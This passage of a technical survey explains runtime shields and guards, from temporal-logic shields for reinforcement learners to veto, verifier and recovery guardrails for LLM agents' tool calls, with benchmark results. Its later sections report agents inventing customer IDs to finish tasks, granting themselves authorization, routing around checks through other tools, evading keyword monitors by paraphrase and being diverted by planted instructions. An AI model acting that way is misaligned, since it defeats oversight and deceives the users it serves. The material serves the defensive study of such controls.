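Adding a liveness rule can also expose gaps in the specification. In one of Georgescu and colleagues' test problems, a controller pumps water out of a mine. The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, because pumping could then cause an explosion. The team also required that high water always eventually clears. No controller can guarantee this, because methane might stay forever and keep the pump off. The synthesis tool detects the conflict, and the team resolved it by assuming that methane-free periods long enough to pump keep recurring. Liveness rules often need an assumption like this, because the environment could otherwise block the agent's goal forever.

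### The price of a fixed controller

Synthesis can also enforce the goal by producing a complete controller, which specifies one action for every situation and meets the whole rule, including the liveness part. For the basic mine rules, the controller keeps the pump off whenever there is methane, and otherwise runs it only when the water is high.

This controller's drawback is that it replaces the agent. The rule also allows pumping before the water gets high, which might be worthwhile when electricity is cheap, but the fixed controller never does it. Georgescu and colleagues measured the lost reward in an environment where methane and high water sometimes occurred together, which the original specification had assumed would never happen. A fixed controller synthesized from a corrected specification averaged a reward of −1,018, while a learning agent averaged −765 behind a shield that their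 system corrected during the run. Both met the corrected rule every time. A learner without a shield averaged −672 but never met the rule. The shielded learner therefore closed about three-quarters of the reward gap between the fixed controller and the unshielded learner.

### Permissive strategies

A permissive strategy is a compromise between a shield and a fixed controller. It gives the agent a set of allowed actions at each step, chosen so that every run that stays within these sets satisfies the whole rule. *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* (Wen, Ehlers and Topcu, 2015) computes such a strategy, deletes every move it doesn't allow, and then uses a learning algorithm to search the remaining moves for the highest reward. The agent can explore these moves freely without breaking the rule, and nobody has to know the reward function in advance.

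For a safety rule, this loses nothing, because the most permissive strategy includes the best way of keeping to the rule. Liveness rules generally have no such strategy. The robot, for example, may wait once before charging, or a thousand times, and each of these plans satisfies "eventually charge". A strategy that included all of them would have to allow waiting at every step, so it would also allow waiting forever. If waiting earns a reward, there may be no best plan, since waiting one step longer always earns a little more.

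The designer therefore has to leave out some acceptable plans. Wen, Ehlers and Topcu measured how much reward this loses in a 3×3 grid, where a robot had to avoid a second robot and keep returning to either of two corners. The first robot earned a reward whenever the two were diagonal to each other, and its discounted total could not exceed 10. They compared a permissive strategy computed directly from the rule with several that added a deadline, a counter that limits the moves between corner visits. Each version of the rule with a deadline is a safety rule, so it has a most permissive strategy.

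| Limit on the counter | Best reward learned | Learning time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| None (computed directly) | 5.74 | 10 |
| 4 | 8.09 | 10 |
| 8 | 9.24 | 27 |
| 14 | 9.70 | 84 |
| 20 | 9.86 | 276 |

The strategy without a deadline did worst. It had no counter to track how long ago the robot last visited a corner, so it could not let the robot linger for a while and then call it back. Raising the limit from 4 to 20 increased the reward by about 22%, but learning took 28 times as long because the game had more states.

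The method also scales poorly. In a 10×10 grid with only the collision rule, computing the strategy took five minutes and learning took another 13. Alshiekh and colleagues add that it doesn't work with function approximation, which includes the neural networks that most modern agents use. It also needs a model of the whole system, not just the parts that matter to the rule. And because the agent learns inside the strategy, it has to learn again for each new rule.

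### Strategy templates

Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, found a more compact way to describe many strategies at once. Instead of listing the allowed actions at every step and for every possible history, a strategy template attaches three kinds of condition to individual actions:

- **Unsafe actions**, which the agent must never take.
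- **Co-live actions**, which the agent may take for a while but must eventually stop taking.
- **Live groups**, which are sets of actions that make progress. If the agent keeps returning to states where a group's actions are available, it must keep taking at least one of them.

Driving into the pit is unsafe for the robot. If the charger has two entrances, the moves through them form a live group, and the robot may use either one. If the robot must also eventually leave a building site for good, the moves back to the site are co-live.

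A live group sets no deadline, so the robot can wait a thousand times before it enters the charger, as long as it doesn't wait forever. A template avoids the problem with permissive strategies because this condition applies to the run as a whole, so the template doesn't have to specify the step at which waiting stops being acceptable. One template can therefore describe infinitely many strategies.

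The algorithm for a rule like "visit the charger again and again" works backwards from the goal. It first finds the winning region for this rule and discards the unsafe moves, which are those that leave this region. It then takes the states that inevitably lead to the charger, finds the states from which the agent can move into that set, and makes those moves the first live group. It adds the new states to the set and repeats until the set covers the whole region. The added states form layers around the charger, and each live group contains the moves that take the agent one layer closer.

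In the worst case, computing a template takes no longer than computing an ordinary strategy. For safety rules, the template covers every strategy that follows the rule, but it can miss some for more general rules.

If one entrance to the charger jams, the other is still in the live group, so the robot can switch without any new computation. Templates are also easy to combine. If the robot gets a second rule, an algorithm computes a template for it and merges the two sets of conditions. Merging can fail when the conditions conflict, for instance if one rule makes every action in another rule's live group unsafe. The algorithm then has to recompute part of the template, so the method can miss a solution that exists. In tests on 1,400 games adapted from a synthesis competition, however, it found the full winning region every time. It was about as fast as the leading existing tool when all the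 rules were known at the start, and much faster when many rules arrived one at a time.

The original algorithms assume the agent and the environment take turns. *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (2026) extends templates to games where both players move at the same time.

### From a template to a shield

A template describes what the agent must do in the long run, but a shield has to act at each step, so *Follow the STARs* uses counters to connect the two. Its Strategy-Template-based Adaptive Runtime Shields (STARs) work on a trained policy that gives each action a probability. The shield changes these probabilities just before the agent picks an action and leaves the policy unchanged.

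Let $\mu(a)$ be the probability that the policy gives to action $a$ in the current state. For each co-live action, the shield keeps a count $n_a$ of how often the agent has taken it. For each live group $H$, it keeps a count $c_H$ of how many times the agent has visited a state where the group was available and skipped it. This second count returns to zero whenever the agent takes an action from the group. The shield first computes a weight for each action:

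$$\mu''(a) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a \text{ is unsafe} \\ \mu(a) - \gamma\, n_a & \text{if } a \text{ is co-live} \\ \mu(a) + \gamma\, c_H & \text{if } a \text{ belongs to live group } H \\ \mu(a) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

It then sets negative weights to zero, rescales the rest so that they sum to one, and removes every action whose share is at or below a threshold $\theta$:

$$\mu'(a) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \mathcal{N}(\mu'')(a) \le \theta \\ \mathcal{N}(\mu'')(a) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

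where $\mathcal{N}$ stands for the rescaling. After one more rescaling, the agent draws its action from the result. The enforcement parameter $\gamma$ controls how quickly the pressure builds up. At values near 0 the shield hardly disturbs the policy, and at values near 1 it pushes hard after a single skipped visit.

Co-live actions lose weight for the same reason that live ones gain it. With $\gamma = 0.1$, a co-live action's weight reaches zero after the agent has taken it ten times, and it stays at zero because the action's count never resets.

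### The charging robot with numbers

Suppose the robot reaches a spot next to both the pit and the charger. Its policy gives probability 0.5 to an unsafe move, 0.4 to waiting and 0.1 to charging. Let $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\theta = 0.1$.

On the first visit, the count is zero. The shield removes the unsafe move, which leaves a weight of 0.4 for waiting and 0.1 for charging, so the robot waits with probability 80% and charges with probability 20%. Each time the robot waits instead of charging, the weight of charging grows by 0.1. After five visits without charging, that weight is 0.6 and the two weights add up to 1.

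| Skipped visits | Weight of waiting | Weight of charging | Chance of charging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 60% |
| 15 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 80% |
| 35 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 100% |

In the last row, waiting's share is $0.4/4.0 = 10\%$. This equals the threshold, so the shield removes waiting and the robot has to charge. With $\gamma = 0.5$, this happens after only seven skipped visits.

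In practice, the robot will almost never reach 35. It skips about two visits on average before it charges, and the chance that it skips five in a row is about 7%, falling to about 0.03% for ten. If the shield only removed the unsafe move and never increased the weight of charging, the robot would skip four visits on average, and the chance of skipping ten in a row would be about 11%. The growing weight makes long delays rare, and the threshold guarantees that the robot eventually charges.

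The threshold also gives a limit that doesn't depend on the policy. For a live group, *Follow the STARs* proves that the count can never exceed

$$K = \max\left(1,\; \frac{1/\theta - 1}{\gamma}\right),$$

which is 90 visits for $\gamma = \theta = 0.1$ and 18 for $\gamma = 0.5$. The charging robot reaches its limit sooner because its policy gave some weight to charging from the start and the shield had removed the unsafe move.

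A high threshold also removes harmless actions, because it applies to every action. With $\theta = 0.1$, the shield removes any action that the policy takes 10% of the time or less, even if that action is occasionally the best one. In a state with ten equally likely actions, it would remove them all. The formula also fails if the policy is certain to take an unsafe action, since there may be nothing left to rescale. Giving every action a small probability before applying the shield fixes this.

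### What the theorems promise

The main theorem is that a shielded agent starting in the winning region satisfies the rule, for any positive $\gamma$ and a suitable threshold. The theorem has two versions. The first treats every chance event as an opponent's move and guarantees the rule on every possible run. The second leaves chance events random and guarantees the rule with probability 1. The second version suits a robot that moves on a slippery floor and could in principle slip away from the charger every time, but in practice won't.

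Neither version needs the environment's transition probabilities, but both need its transition graph, a complete list of the states and of which states each action can lead to. That is a strong requirement. Extra transitions in an abstraction only make a safety shield more cautious, but for liveness they can be as harmful as missing ones. If the abstraction contains a nonexistent path to the charger, the shield will keep steering the robot towards a dead end.

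Further theorems concern how much the shield changes the agent's behaviour. Take any number of steps, say 1,000, and any tolerance. If $\gamma$ and $\theta$ are small enough, every possible course of events over those steps that can still end in compliance keeps at least its original probability, minus the tolerance. A similar result holds for reward:

- If the reward is discounted, so that early steps count most, the shielded agent can get as close as the designer likes to the original policy's reward. The condition is that every state belongs to the winning region.
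- If the reward is a long-run average, the agent must also be able to travel back and forth indefinitely between the places that earn reward and the places that the rule requires. A charger behind a one-way door would fail this condition, since the robot could never return to the rewarding part of the warehouse.

These theorems show that suitable values exist, not that any particular $\gamma$ is harmless. Keeping the policy nearly undisturbed also conflicts with limiting skipped visits. With $\gamma = 0.001$ and $\theta = 0.1$, the policy is barely disturbed over a short run, but the robot could skip the charger 9,000 times in the worst case. This still satisfies the rule "again and again", which doesn't specify how often. If the charger is several layers away, the robot may hesitate at each layer, so the guaranteed frequency of visits falls exponentially with the number of layers.

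One advantage is that the designer can change $\gamma$ during a run. The robot can work with a low value while its battery is full and switch to a high one when the battery runs down. New rules can also be added during a run, and the guarantee still holds if the robot is then in the combined winning region of the old and new rules.

### Experiments

The FactoryBot experiments measure how much the guidance reduces the reward. The team generated 383 square grids, 5 to 13 cells on each side, with random walls. In each grid, they trained a robot to maximize its average reward and then added the rule that it must repeatedly visit a target region. In 194 "close" grids, the distance between the reward and the target was 10% to 20% of the grid's width. In 189 "far" grids, it was 70% to 90%. Each robot ran for 100,000 steps, and the team varied $\gamma$ from about 0.001 to 1.

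As $\gamma$ increased, the robots visited the target more often and their average reward fell further below the maximum. Both effects were steeper in the far grids, where a visit takes longer. In grids ten cells wide, a round trip takes at least 14 to 18 steps in a far grid and 2 to 4 in a close one. A robot that makes one trip every 100 steps would spend roughly 16% of its time travelling in the far grid and 3% in the close one.

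The comparison method added randomness to the policy. This is a fair baseline because a robot that can get from any cell to any other, and gives every action some probability, will reach the target infinitely often with probability 1. It therefore satisfies the rule without a shield, but its visits may be extremely rare. The randomized robots never exceeded a very low visiting frequency, while the shielded ones visited far more often for a similar reward. The shield's practical benefit in these grids was therefore more frequent visits, which the rule doesn't require. The team could not compare STARs with the closest earlier method for enforcing liveness because that method's software isn't publicly available.

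A second set of tests measured how the computation scales in Overcooked-AI, a game in which two agents cook together. Under the rule, the agents had to keep making soups that met an extra recipe requirement. The graphs had between 68,000 and 2.2 million states. Computing the shield took up to about an hour and was done once, before the agents started.

The third test dropped the requirement for an accurate graph. In LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft with continuous, eight-dimensional dynamics must land without crashing. The team trained a policy that landed safely but not necessarily on the helipad, which they placed at random. They computed a shield from a 60×60 grid of positions, on the crude assumption that each thruster moves the craft one cell. The table shows the results from 200 random starts.

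| Protection | Landed on the helipad | Average steps to land there |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5% | 5,868 |
| Safety shield | 31% | 8,082 |
| STARs | 87% | 4,650 |

The safety shield only tried to stop the craft from leaving the area or landing outside the pad. It tripled the success rate, but it didn't help the craft find the pad, and the craft took longest to reach it. Adding live groups nearly tripled the rate again and almost halved the time. With 200 runs each, these differences are far too large to be due to chance. Still, 13% of the runs with live groups failed, and the 87% success rate depended on a good choice of $\gamma$. The theorems don't apply here because the grid doesn't describe how the craft really moves. When the graph is inaccurate, STARs are a useful heuristic without a guarantee.

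### The veto inside the guidance

STARs combine a veto with guidance, and the guidance depends on the veto because making a good action more likely is a slow and unreliable way to prevent a bad one. If a designer kept the live group in the charging example but allowed the unsafe move, the robot would have a 50% chance of driving into the pit on its first visit. Even if it survived five visits without charging, the extra weight on charging would only reduce the chance of the unsafe move to 33% on the next one. Reducing that chance to the threshold would take 40 visits without charging.

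The dependence also comes from how the algorithm builds the template. It removes the unsafe moves first and computes the live groups only within the winning region. The live groups therefore guide a robot to the charger as long as it stays in that region. If it leaves, the template contains no way back, and for a safety rule there may not be one.

Guidance doesn't need a veto when no action is dangerous. If the robot can reach the target from every cell, as in grids like FactoryBot's, it can recover from any detour, so the template for "visit the target again and again" contains only live groups and blocks no actions.

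Even then, the guidance is binding. The shield changes the policy's action probabilities directly, and once waiting falls to the threshold, the robot must charge. In one respect this is more forceful than an ordinary safety shield, which would never remove a safe action such as waiting. Synthesized guidance of this kind therefore extends a shield from safety to liveness rather than replacing it. It also requires direct access to the agent's action probabilities and a complete graph of what each action can lead to, and a developer who adds written advice to a language model's context has neither.

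## Blocking an LLM agent's tool calls

Every tool call an LLM agent makes passes through ordinary software before it runs, so adding a veto is easy. The software can inspect the call and return an error instead of running it. Deciding which calls to block is much harder. The shields for water tanks and grid worlds relied on a short list of actions, a rule written in logic and a model of what could happen next, and an agent that sends emails or changes bookings usually has none of these.

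### Which guarantees weaken

Both kinds of shield work from a complete list of actions, which doesn't exist for emails. This weakens the guarantee that the agent always has an acceptable action left. The software can still refuse a call, but the agent must then find an alternative by itself. Refusing can also be unsafe. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland et al., 2025) gives the example of an agent steering a car towards an obstacle at high speed, where refusing to steer causes the crash.

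Free text also makes it hard to tell what a call does. To enforce "never send the ID number", a shield must detect whether an email contains the number, and the correctness theorem assumes that this detection is correct. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield for an agent that plans medical evacuations. The shield classifies unmarked text by searching for a fixed list of words, and the paper acknowledges that an attacker can defeat it by paraphrasing. Its guarantee for rules about content therefore holds only when the word list classifies the text correctly.

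The rules usually start as prose too, for example in a staff handbook. A shield computed from a formula guarantees only that the formula holds, even if the formula misstates the handbook. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Observations also arrive as prose and can be false. If a customer falsely claims to have booked an hour ago, a check based on the conversation will give a different result from one based on the booking database.

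Finally, there is rarely a reliable model of what users, websites and other people will do next. Without one, nobody can compute a winning region, so a typical guard checks only whether the next call breaks a rule. The same kind of check would allow the water tank's valve to open at 94 litres. The guard also can't guarantee minimal interference, because that depends on knowing which violations could still follow.

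Kekatos and colleagues recover some of the foresight with a shield that keeps a model of the systems the agent's tools change. The shield applies each proposed call to a copy of that model and runs the call only if the result breaks no rule. This is feasible because the effects of software tools are much more predictable than those of people. One rule also forbids opening a data channel through which a casualty's record could reach an unauthorized organization, even if the record hasn't moved yet. The rule's author set this earlier veto by hand, without computing a winning region.

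The water tank has one inflow valve, but several software tools can have the same effect. The team found that three of the tools that could place a record skipped the location check, so an agent could copy a record to a forbidden place. The agent could also grant itself the authorization that another rule required. The team fixed the first fault by testing every tool that can place a record and the second by recording who issued each authorization. The rules were correct, but they had no effect on calls that bypassed the check.

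### Rules written by hand

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing rules that software checks while an agent runs. Each rule has a trigger, a list of conditions and a response. For example, a rule for a banking agent might trigger before any transfer, check whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and if so, ask the user to confirm.

When a rule applies, the system can stop the agent, run a predefined action, ask the user, or ask the language model to reconsider. The first two responses are deterministic, and so is the check for whether a rule applies if its conditions are ordinary code. The other two leave the decision to a person or a model. Checking the conditions took under three milliseconds on average, compared with 10 to 25 seconds for an agent run.

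In simulated household tasks, an agent without rules carried out dangerous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop, in up to 79% of cases, depending on the type of hazard. With the rules, it carried out none and still completed 54.26% of safe tasks, compared with 58.62% without them. This is a good result for a veto, but Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the benchmark's own hazards, so it is weak evidence that the rules would block hazards nobody had described.

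Their results for an agent that writes and runs code include both missed bugs and false alarms. The agent tried to run 422 programs in response to risky instructions, and the rules flagged 333 of them. In 58 of the other 89, the agent hadn't written the requested bug, so there was nothing to flag. Most of the remaining 31 involved side-channel vulnerabilities, a category where the rules flagged only 3 of 25 programs. The researchers inspected the 333 flagged programs, judged 58 harmless, and let those run.

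Writing rules takes expertise, so Wang and colleagues also asked OpenAI's o1 model to write them. For the household agent, these rules had a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%, meaning that nearly everything they blocked was dangerous but they missed about three hazards in ten. One rule missed the danger of heating a kettle full of wine. Another, based on a vague instruction about pouring liquids safely, banned all pouring, including watering plants. The software applies each rule consistently, so it also repeats any mistake the model made in writing it.

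Checking each call separately also misses violations that build up over several calls. In one of Kekatos and colleagues' scenarios, an agent obtains a protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, adds ammunition to the cargo description and sends the aircraft across. No single step is forbidden, but together they misuse the medical emblem. In the team's tests, a per-call checker in the style of AgentSpec let six of nine attacks succeed and refused calls in three of nine legitimate runs. In its strictest setting, the team's own shield, which tracks locations, past authorizations and text content, stopped all nine attacks and refused no legitimate calls.

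The same team designed the attacks, the rules and the simplified checker. The comparison is evidence against checks without memory, but not against hand-written rules in general, because AgentSpec's conditions can read the whole run so far.

### Rules extracted from documents, and models as judges

A policy handbook may contain hundreds of rules, too many to code by hand. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses a language model to convert such documents into temporal logic. GPT-4o first extracts each policy with its definitions and scope, then translates it into rules built from simple true-or-false statements. Further passes split vague rules and merge duplicates, and human experts may correct the result. The system groups the rules by the kind of action they govern, so a purchase, for example, isn't checked against rules about deleting data.

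When the agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent retrieves the relevant rules and uses language models and other tools to decide which facts are true. A program then checks each rule against those facts. Because some extracted rules may be wrong or unimportant, the final verdict doesn't treat every broken rule as a reason to block. Each rule $r$ has a weight $\theta_r$, learned from examples of safe and unsafe actions, and the system gives each possible situation $\mu$ the probability

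$$P(\mu) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp \sum_{r\,:\,\mu \text{ satisfies } r} \theta_r,$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. It compares the situation in which the agent acts with the otherwise identical one in which it doesn't, and allows the action if

$$P(\text{act}) - P(\text{don't act}) \ge \epsilon.$$

Suppose that acting would break one rule and not acting would break none. If the rule's weight is 2, the two probabilities are 12% and 88%, a difference of −0.76. If its weight is 0.2, they are 45% and 55%, a difference of −0.10. With $\epsilon = -0.2$, the system blocks the action in the first case and allows it in the second, even though the logical check found a violation in both. This reduces false alarms, but means that a formally verified violation doesn't guarantee a veto.

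The simplest alternative is to show a language model the policy and the agent's behaviour and ask whether the behaviour complies. Chen and colleagues tested two versions with GPT-4o, one that checks the whole policy in a single prompt and one that checks each rule separately. The table shows their results averaged over two kinds of attack on web agents.

| Guard | Correct verdicts | Safe runs flagged | Broken rules identified | Seconds per run |
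|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt for the whole policy | 75% | 7% | 32% | 6.5 |
| One prompt per rule | 82% | 17% | 72% | 78 |
| ShieldAgent | 91% | 5% | 90% | 32 |

Asking about each rule separately finds more violations but raises more false alarms, because one mistaken answer flags the whole run. At about 29 questions per run, an error rate of 0.6% per question would produce the 17% false alarm rate in the table if the errors were independent. The single prompt often reached the right verdict without identifying the broken rule, so these verdicts give the agent little help in correcting its plan.

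ShieldAgent was the most accurate of the three, but its 9% error rate falls far short of the guarantee a computed shield gives. Chen and colleagues also had the guards give a web agent feedback after each step. On tasks involving the software platform GitLab, ShieldAgent raised the share of successful runs that followed the policy from 22.8% to 50.7%, so about half of the successful runs still broke a rule.

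The three approaches differ in how much of the verdict depends on fixed code.

| Source of the verdict | What is deterministic | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | Whether a coded condition holds | Missing rules, conditions that are too narrow or too broad |
| Extracted rules | The logical check and the weighted score, once the facts are set | The translation, the facts, the learned weights |
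| A model as judge | Only the execution of the block | The whole verdict |

All three can be binding, since software can refuse to run a call whoever or whatever reached the verdict.

### What refusals do to the task

Kekatos and colleagues counted a shield's refusals in an experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model. In the attacked episodes, they planted an instruction meant to divert the agent. Without the shield, the agent reached a forbidden state in 6 of 12 attacked episodes and 1 of 12 benign ones. With the shield, it never reached one, but the shield refused an average of 2.4 calls per attacked episode and 4.6 per benign episode. Most refusals therefore came in episodes that would probably have ended without a violation.

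The agent could often replan after a refusal, so not every refusal counted here led to a failed task. To measure how often the shield prevented a delivery, the team ran 400 episodes with a scripted planner that knew the travel times but not the rules on sharing records. Without the shield, the planner delivered the casualty's record every time but broke a rule in 77% of episodes. With the shield, it broke no rules and delivered the record in 85% of episodes. No permitted hospital was within reach in the 60 episodes it abandoned, so the shield prevented no delivery that the rules allowed.

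The script made recovery easy, though. When the shield refused a call because of the destination, the planner tried the next hospital, and when an authorization was missing, the planner requested one. A language model has to work out these responses itself.

### Where the 94% figure comes from

Dantas and colleagues describe a study with much bleaker results. A guard stopped 94% of the unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents finished under 5% of their tasks correctly and within the rules. Dantas and colleagues say this happened because the agents got around the blocks in other unsafe ways. They give the evidence their lowest certainty rating because it comes from a single study.

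*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two fairly small models on airline and retail tasks from τ-bench. In the baseline version, the model's tool calls ran immediately. In the most protected version, the same model also acted as a planner and as a verifier with the policy in its prompt. The verifier explained each rejection, but it did not have a strict veto, because the software let the next proposal through after three rejections in a row.

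| Model and tasks | Success without verifier | Of which safe | Success with verifier | Of which safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

All figures are percentages of all runs. Safe success, meaning the agent completed the task within the rules, was already close to zero without a verifier. Adding one left the rate unchanged or slightly higher, so blocking did not cause the low rates.

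The 94% (94.1% exactly) is the share of rule-breaking proposals that the verifier caught in one row, GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks. Yet an automatic audit found invented data, such as made-up customer IDs, in 93.7% of that model's retail runs. If the verifier missed only 6% of violations, a run would need around 45 rule-breaking proposals to have a 93.7% chance of including a missed one. But the protected runs averaged only 26 model calls in total, including the planner's and the verifier's, so the verifier and the audit probably counted different things.

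An agent could complete a task unsafely by inventing data. In one retail run without a verifier, a customer was reluctant to share identifying details, so the agent looked up an invented "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The lookup worked, and the agent completed the task without verifying the customer's identity. Sah and colleagues note that a verifier that reads text struggles to tell whether an identifier came from a real source. They propose a check, written in code, that rejects any identifier that hasn't appeared in an earlier tool result.

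The forced approvals after three rejections had little effect on the results, because only 28 runs reached that point and only one succeeded. The "tax" in the title refers to the extra computation. The verified agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Stronger models might recover better from rejections.

### When blocking raises success

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) found the opposite result on airline tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The benchmark's airline tools are permissive, so a cancellation goes through even if the policy forbids it. With gpt-4o-mini as the agent, 78% of failures left the database in a wrong state without any error message.

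Reddy and colleagues added four gates, short programs that read the database and check a proposed change before it runs. One blocks the cancellation of any reservation that isn't eligible under the fare, timing and insurance rules. The success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second experiment with new random seeds gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks on which all five runs succeed, Pass^5, rose from 8% to 26%. The much stronger gpt-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they did not repeat that test.

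Blocking can help here because a forbidden change makes the final database wrong, which the benchmark counts as a failure. In some tasks, the correct answer is mostly to refuse. For example, one simulated customer lies to get a cancellation that the policy doesn't allow. The gate checks the booking record, regardless of what the customer says. The agents with gates handled this task correctly in all 16 runs, while those without gates did so at most once in 16.

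Most of the gain came from tasks where a gate intervened at least once. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, but two-thirds of the runs still failed. In one task, the agent kept getting the same refusal and never found a permitted plan. Gates gave no measurable benefit in τ²-bench's retail tasks, where the tools already enforce many of the rules.

Gates can also be wrong. The baggage gate was right in only 2 of its 42 blocks, and removing it from a larger set of gates raised success slightly. The cancellation gate blocked 161 calls, all correctly, and accounted for nearly all of the improvement. A faulty gate repeats its mistake whenever the same situation occurs, but an audit can find the mistake. If a gate's program crashes, the software lets the call through.

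Sah and colleagues' results probably differ from Reddy and colleagues' partly because the verdicts came from different sources. In Sah and colleagues' tests, ordinary success barely changed when the verifier was the same small model that had proposed the call. Reddy and colleagues' gates had information that the agent had overlooked or misread. Their gates also returned a reason with each refusal, so some of the benefit may come from that advice rather than the block itself.

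### Intervening before a violation is certain

All these guards act only when a call breaks a rule. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun, 2026) instead estimates how likely the agent is to break a rule later. Its example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Leaving the kitchen is allowed but makes a violation more likely.

An engineer first chooses a few facts that matter to the rule: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. Each combination of facts is a state. From recorded runs, the software counts how often the robot moved from one state to another and builds a Markov chain, which gives the probability of each next state from the current one:

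$$\hat P(s_j \mid s_i) = \frac{n_{ij} + 1}{n_i + k_i}.$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of recorded moves from $s_i$ to $s_j$, $n_i$ is the total number of recorded moves from $s_i$, and $k_i$ is the number of states that could physically come next. Adding one to each count keeps the model from treating a possible move as impossible because it hasn't been recorded. During a run, ProbGuard calculates the probability that the robot will never reach an unsafe state, and intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold $\theta$.

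Suppose the stove is on. From the kitchen, the robot turns it off and finishes 60% of the time and walks out 40% of the time. Once outside, it returns in time 70% of the time and breaks the rule 30% of the time. The probabilities of staying safe satisfy

$$p_{\text{in}} = 0.6 + 0.4\,p_{\text{out}}, \qquad p_{\text{out}} = 0.7\,p_{\text{in}},$$

which gives about 83% in the kitchen and 58% outside. With $\theta = 0.9$, ProbGuard intervenes while the robot is still in the kitchen. With $\theta = 0.7$, it waits until the robot leaves, and with $\theta = 0.5$ it doesn't intervene before the violation.

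A probabilistic shield would rate the risk in the kitchen as low, because it assumes the safest possible behaviour from then on, and a careful robot could turn the stove off. ProbGuard assumes that the robot will behave as it has in the past. This suits an agent that nobody can fully control, but ProbGuard will also interrupt many runs that would have ended safely. In the example, five out of six stops in the kitchen would be unnecessary.

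ProbGuard tests two responses to an alarm in simulated household tasks with gpt-4o-mini. Halting ends the run. Re-prompting adds a warning containing the rule, the current state and the reason for the alarm to the agent's context, and the agent then chooses its next action freely.

| Response | Threshold $\theta$ | Unsafe runs | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
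| Halt | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Re-prompt | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

At the same threshold of 0.9, halting reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60% and re-prompting reduced it by 65.37%. But re-prompting kept 80.4% of the original completion rate, and halting kept less than 18%. Without a monitor, the unsafe and completed runs added up to 100%, so a run apparently counted as completed only if it stayed safe. If so, the strictest halting rule stopped roughly five out of six runs that would have finished safely.

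Re-prompting was better than halting at the looser thresholds. Compared with halting at 0.3, it completed almost as many runs and had half as many unsafe ones. But only halting brought the unsafe rate below 14%. At least with this model, re-prompting suits a designer who can accept one unsafe run in seven, but getting below one in ten requires halting the agent.

The Markov chain is also a rough estimate, because the team used 30 recorded runs per task, while the statistical guarantee they cite would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs for these household models. The chain can also mislead if the chosen facts leave out something important, such as an earlier event that affects what the agent does next.

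Tests with Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model, show how much the threshold matters. At $\theta = 0.3$, ProbGuard warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead and raised no false alarms in the safe test scenarios. At 0.7, it warned up to 38.66 seconds ahead but raised a false alarm in every safe scenario.

### Replacing a refusal with a recovery

Pandya and colleagues offer a third response, replacing the risky action with a safe one. Their guardrail is a learned version of the safety filters used in robotics. A monitor predicts whether an action will lead to trouble, and a fallback policy chooses what to do instead.

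Both depend on a failure margin $\ell(s)$, which measures how far the world is from failure. For a shopping agent that must keep at least $1,000 in the user's account, the margin at a balance of $1,100 is $100, and below $1,000 it is negative. The value of a situation $z$, as the agent represents it, is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the agent does its best to stay safe:

$$V(z) = \max_{\pi}\, \min_{t \ge 0}\, \ell(s_t).$$

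Suppose the agent is about to sign up for a free trial that later costs $40 a month, and no other money goes in or out. If the user can cancel at any time, the best policy is to cancel before the first payment, so the margin stays at $100 and the sign-up is safe. If the trial instead leads into a binding one-year contract, the balance will fall to $620, and the guardrail should replace the sign-up. The two orders might have nearly identical text. ProbGuard would also account for how often this agent forgets to cancel.

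Pandya and colleagues train the guardrail by reinforcement learning. It learns a value $Q(z,a)$ for each action from

$$Q(z,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s') + \gamma \min\left\{\ell(s'),\ \max_{a'} Q(z',a')\right\},$$

where $s'$ and $z'$ describe the next moment and $\gamma$ is a discount factor. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards, so a later gain can make up for an earlier loss. The minimum limits this, because a comfortable balance next month can't cancel out an overdraft today. During a run, the guardrail lets the agent's action through if its value is positive and otherwise uses the fallback. To write the replacement, it combines the safety values with the base model's own word preferences, which keeps the text coherent.

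The team fine-tuned a language model with about a billion parameters as a guardrail and tested it in three simulations, in which an agent steered a car around obstacles, shopped online within a budget, or gave spoken-style directions to a simulated human driver. In all three, guardrails trained on real outcomes predicted failures more accurately than those trained on labelled text or other proxies, with no loss of task performance. Substituting recovery actions also gave better safety and performance than flagging and blocking.

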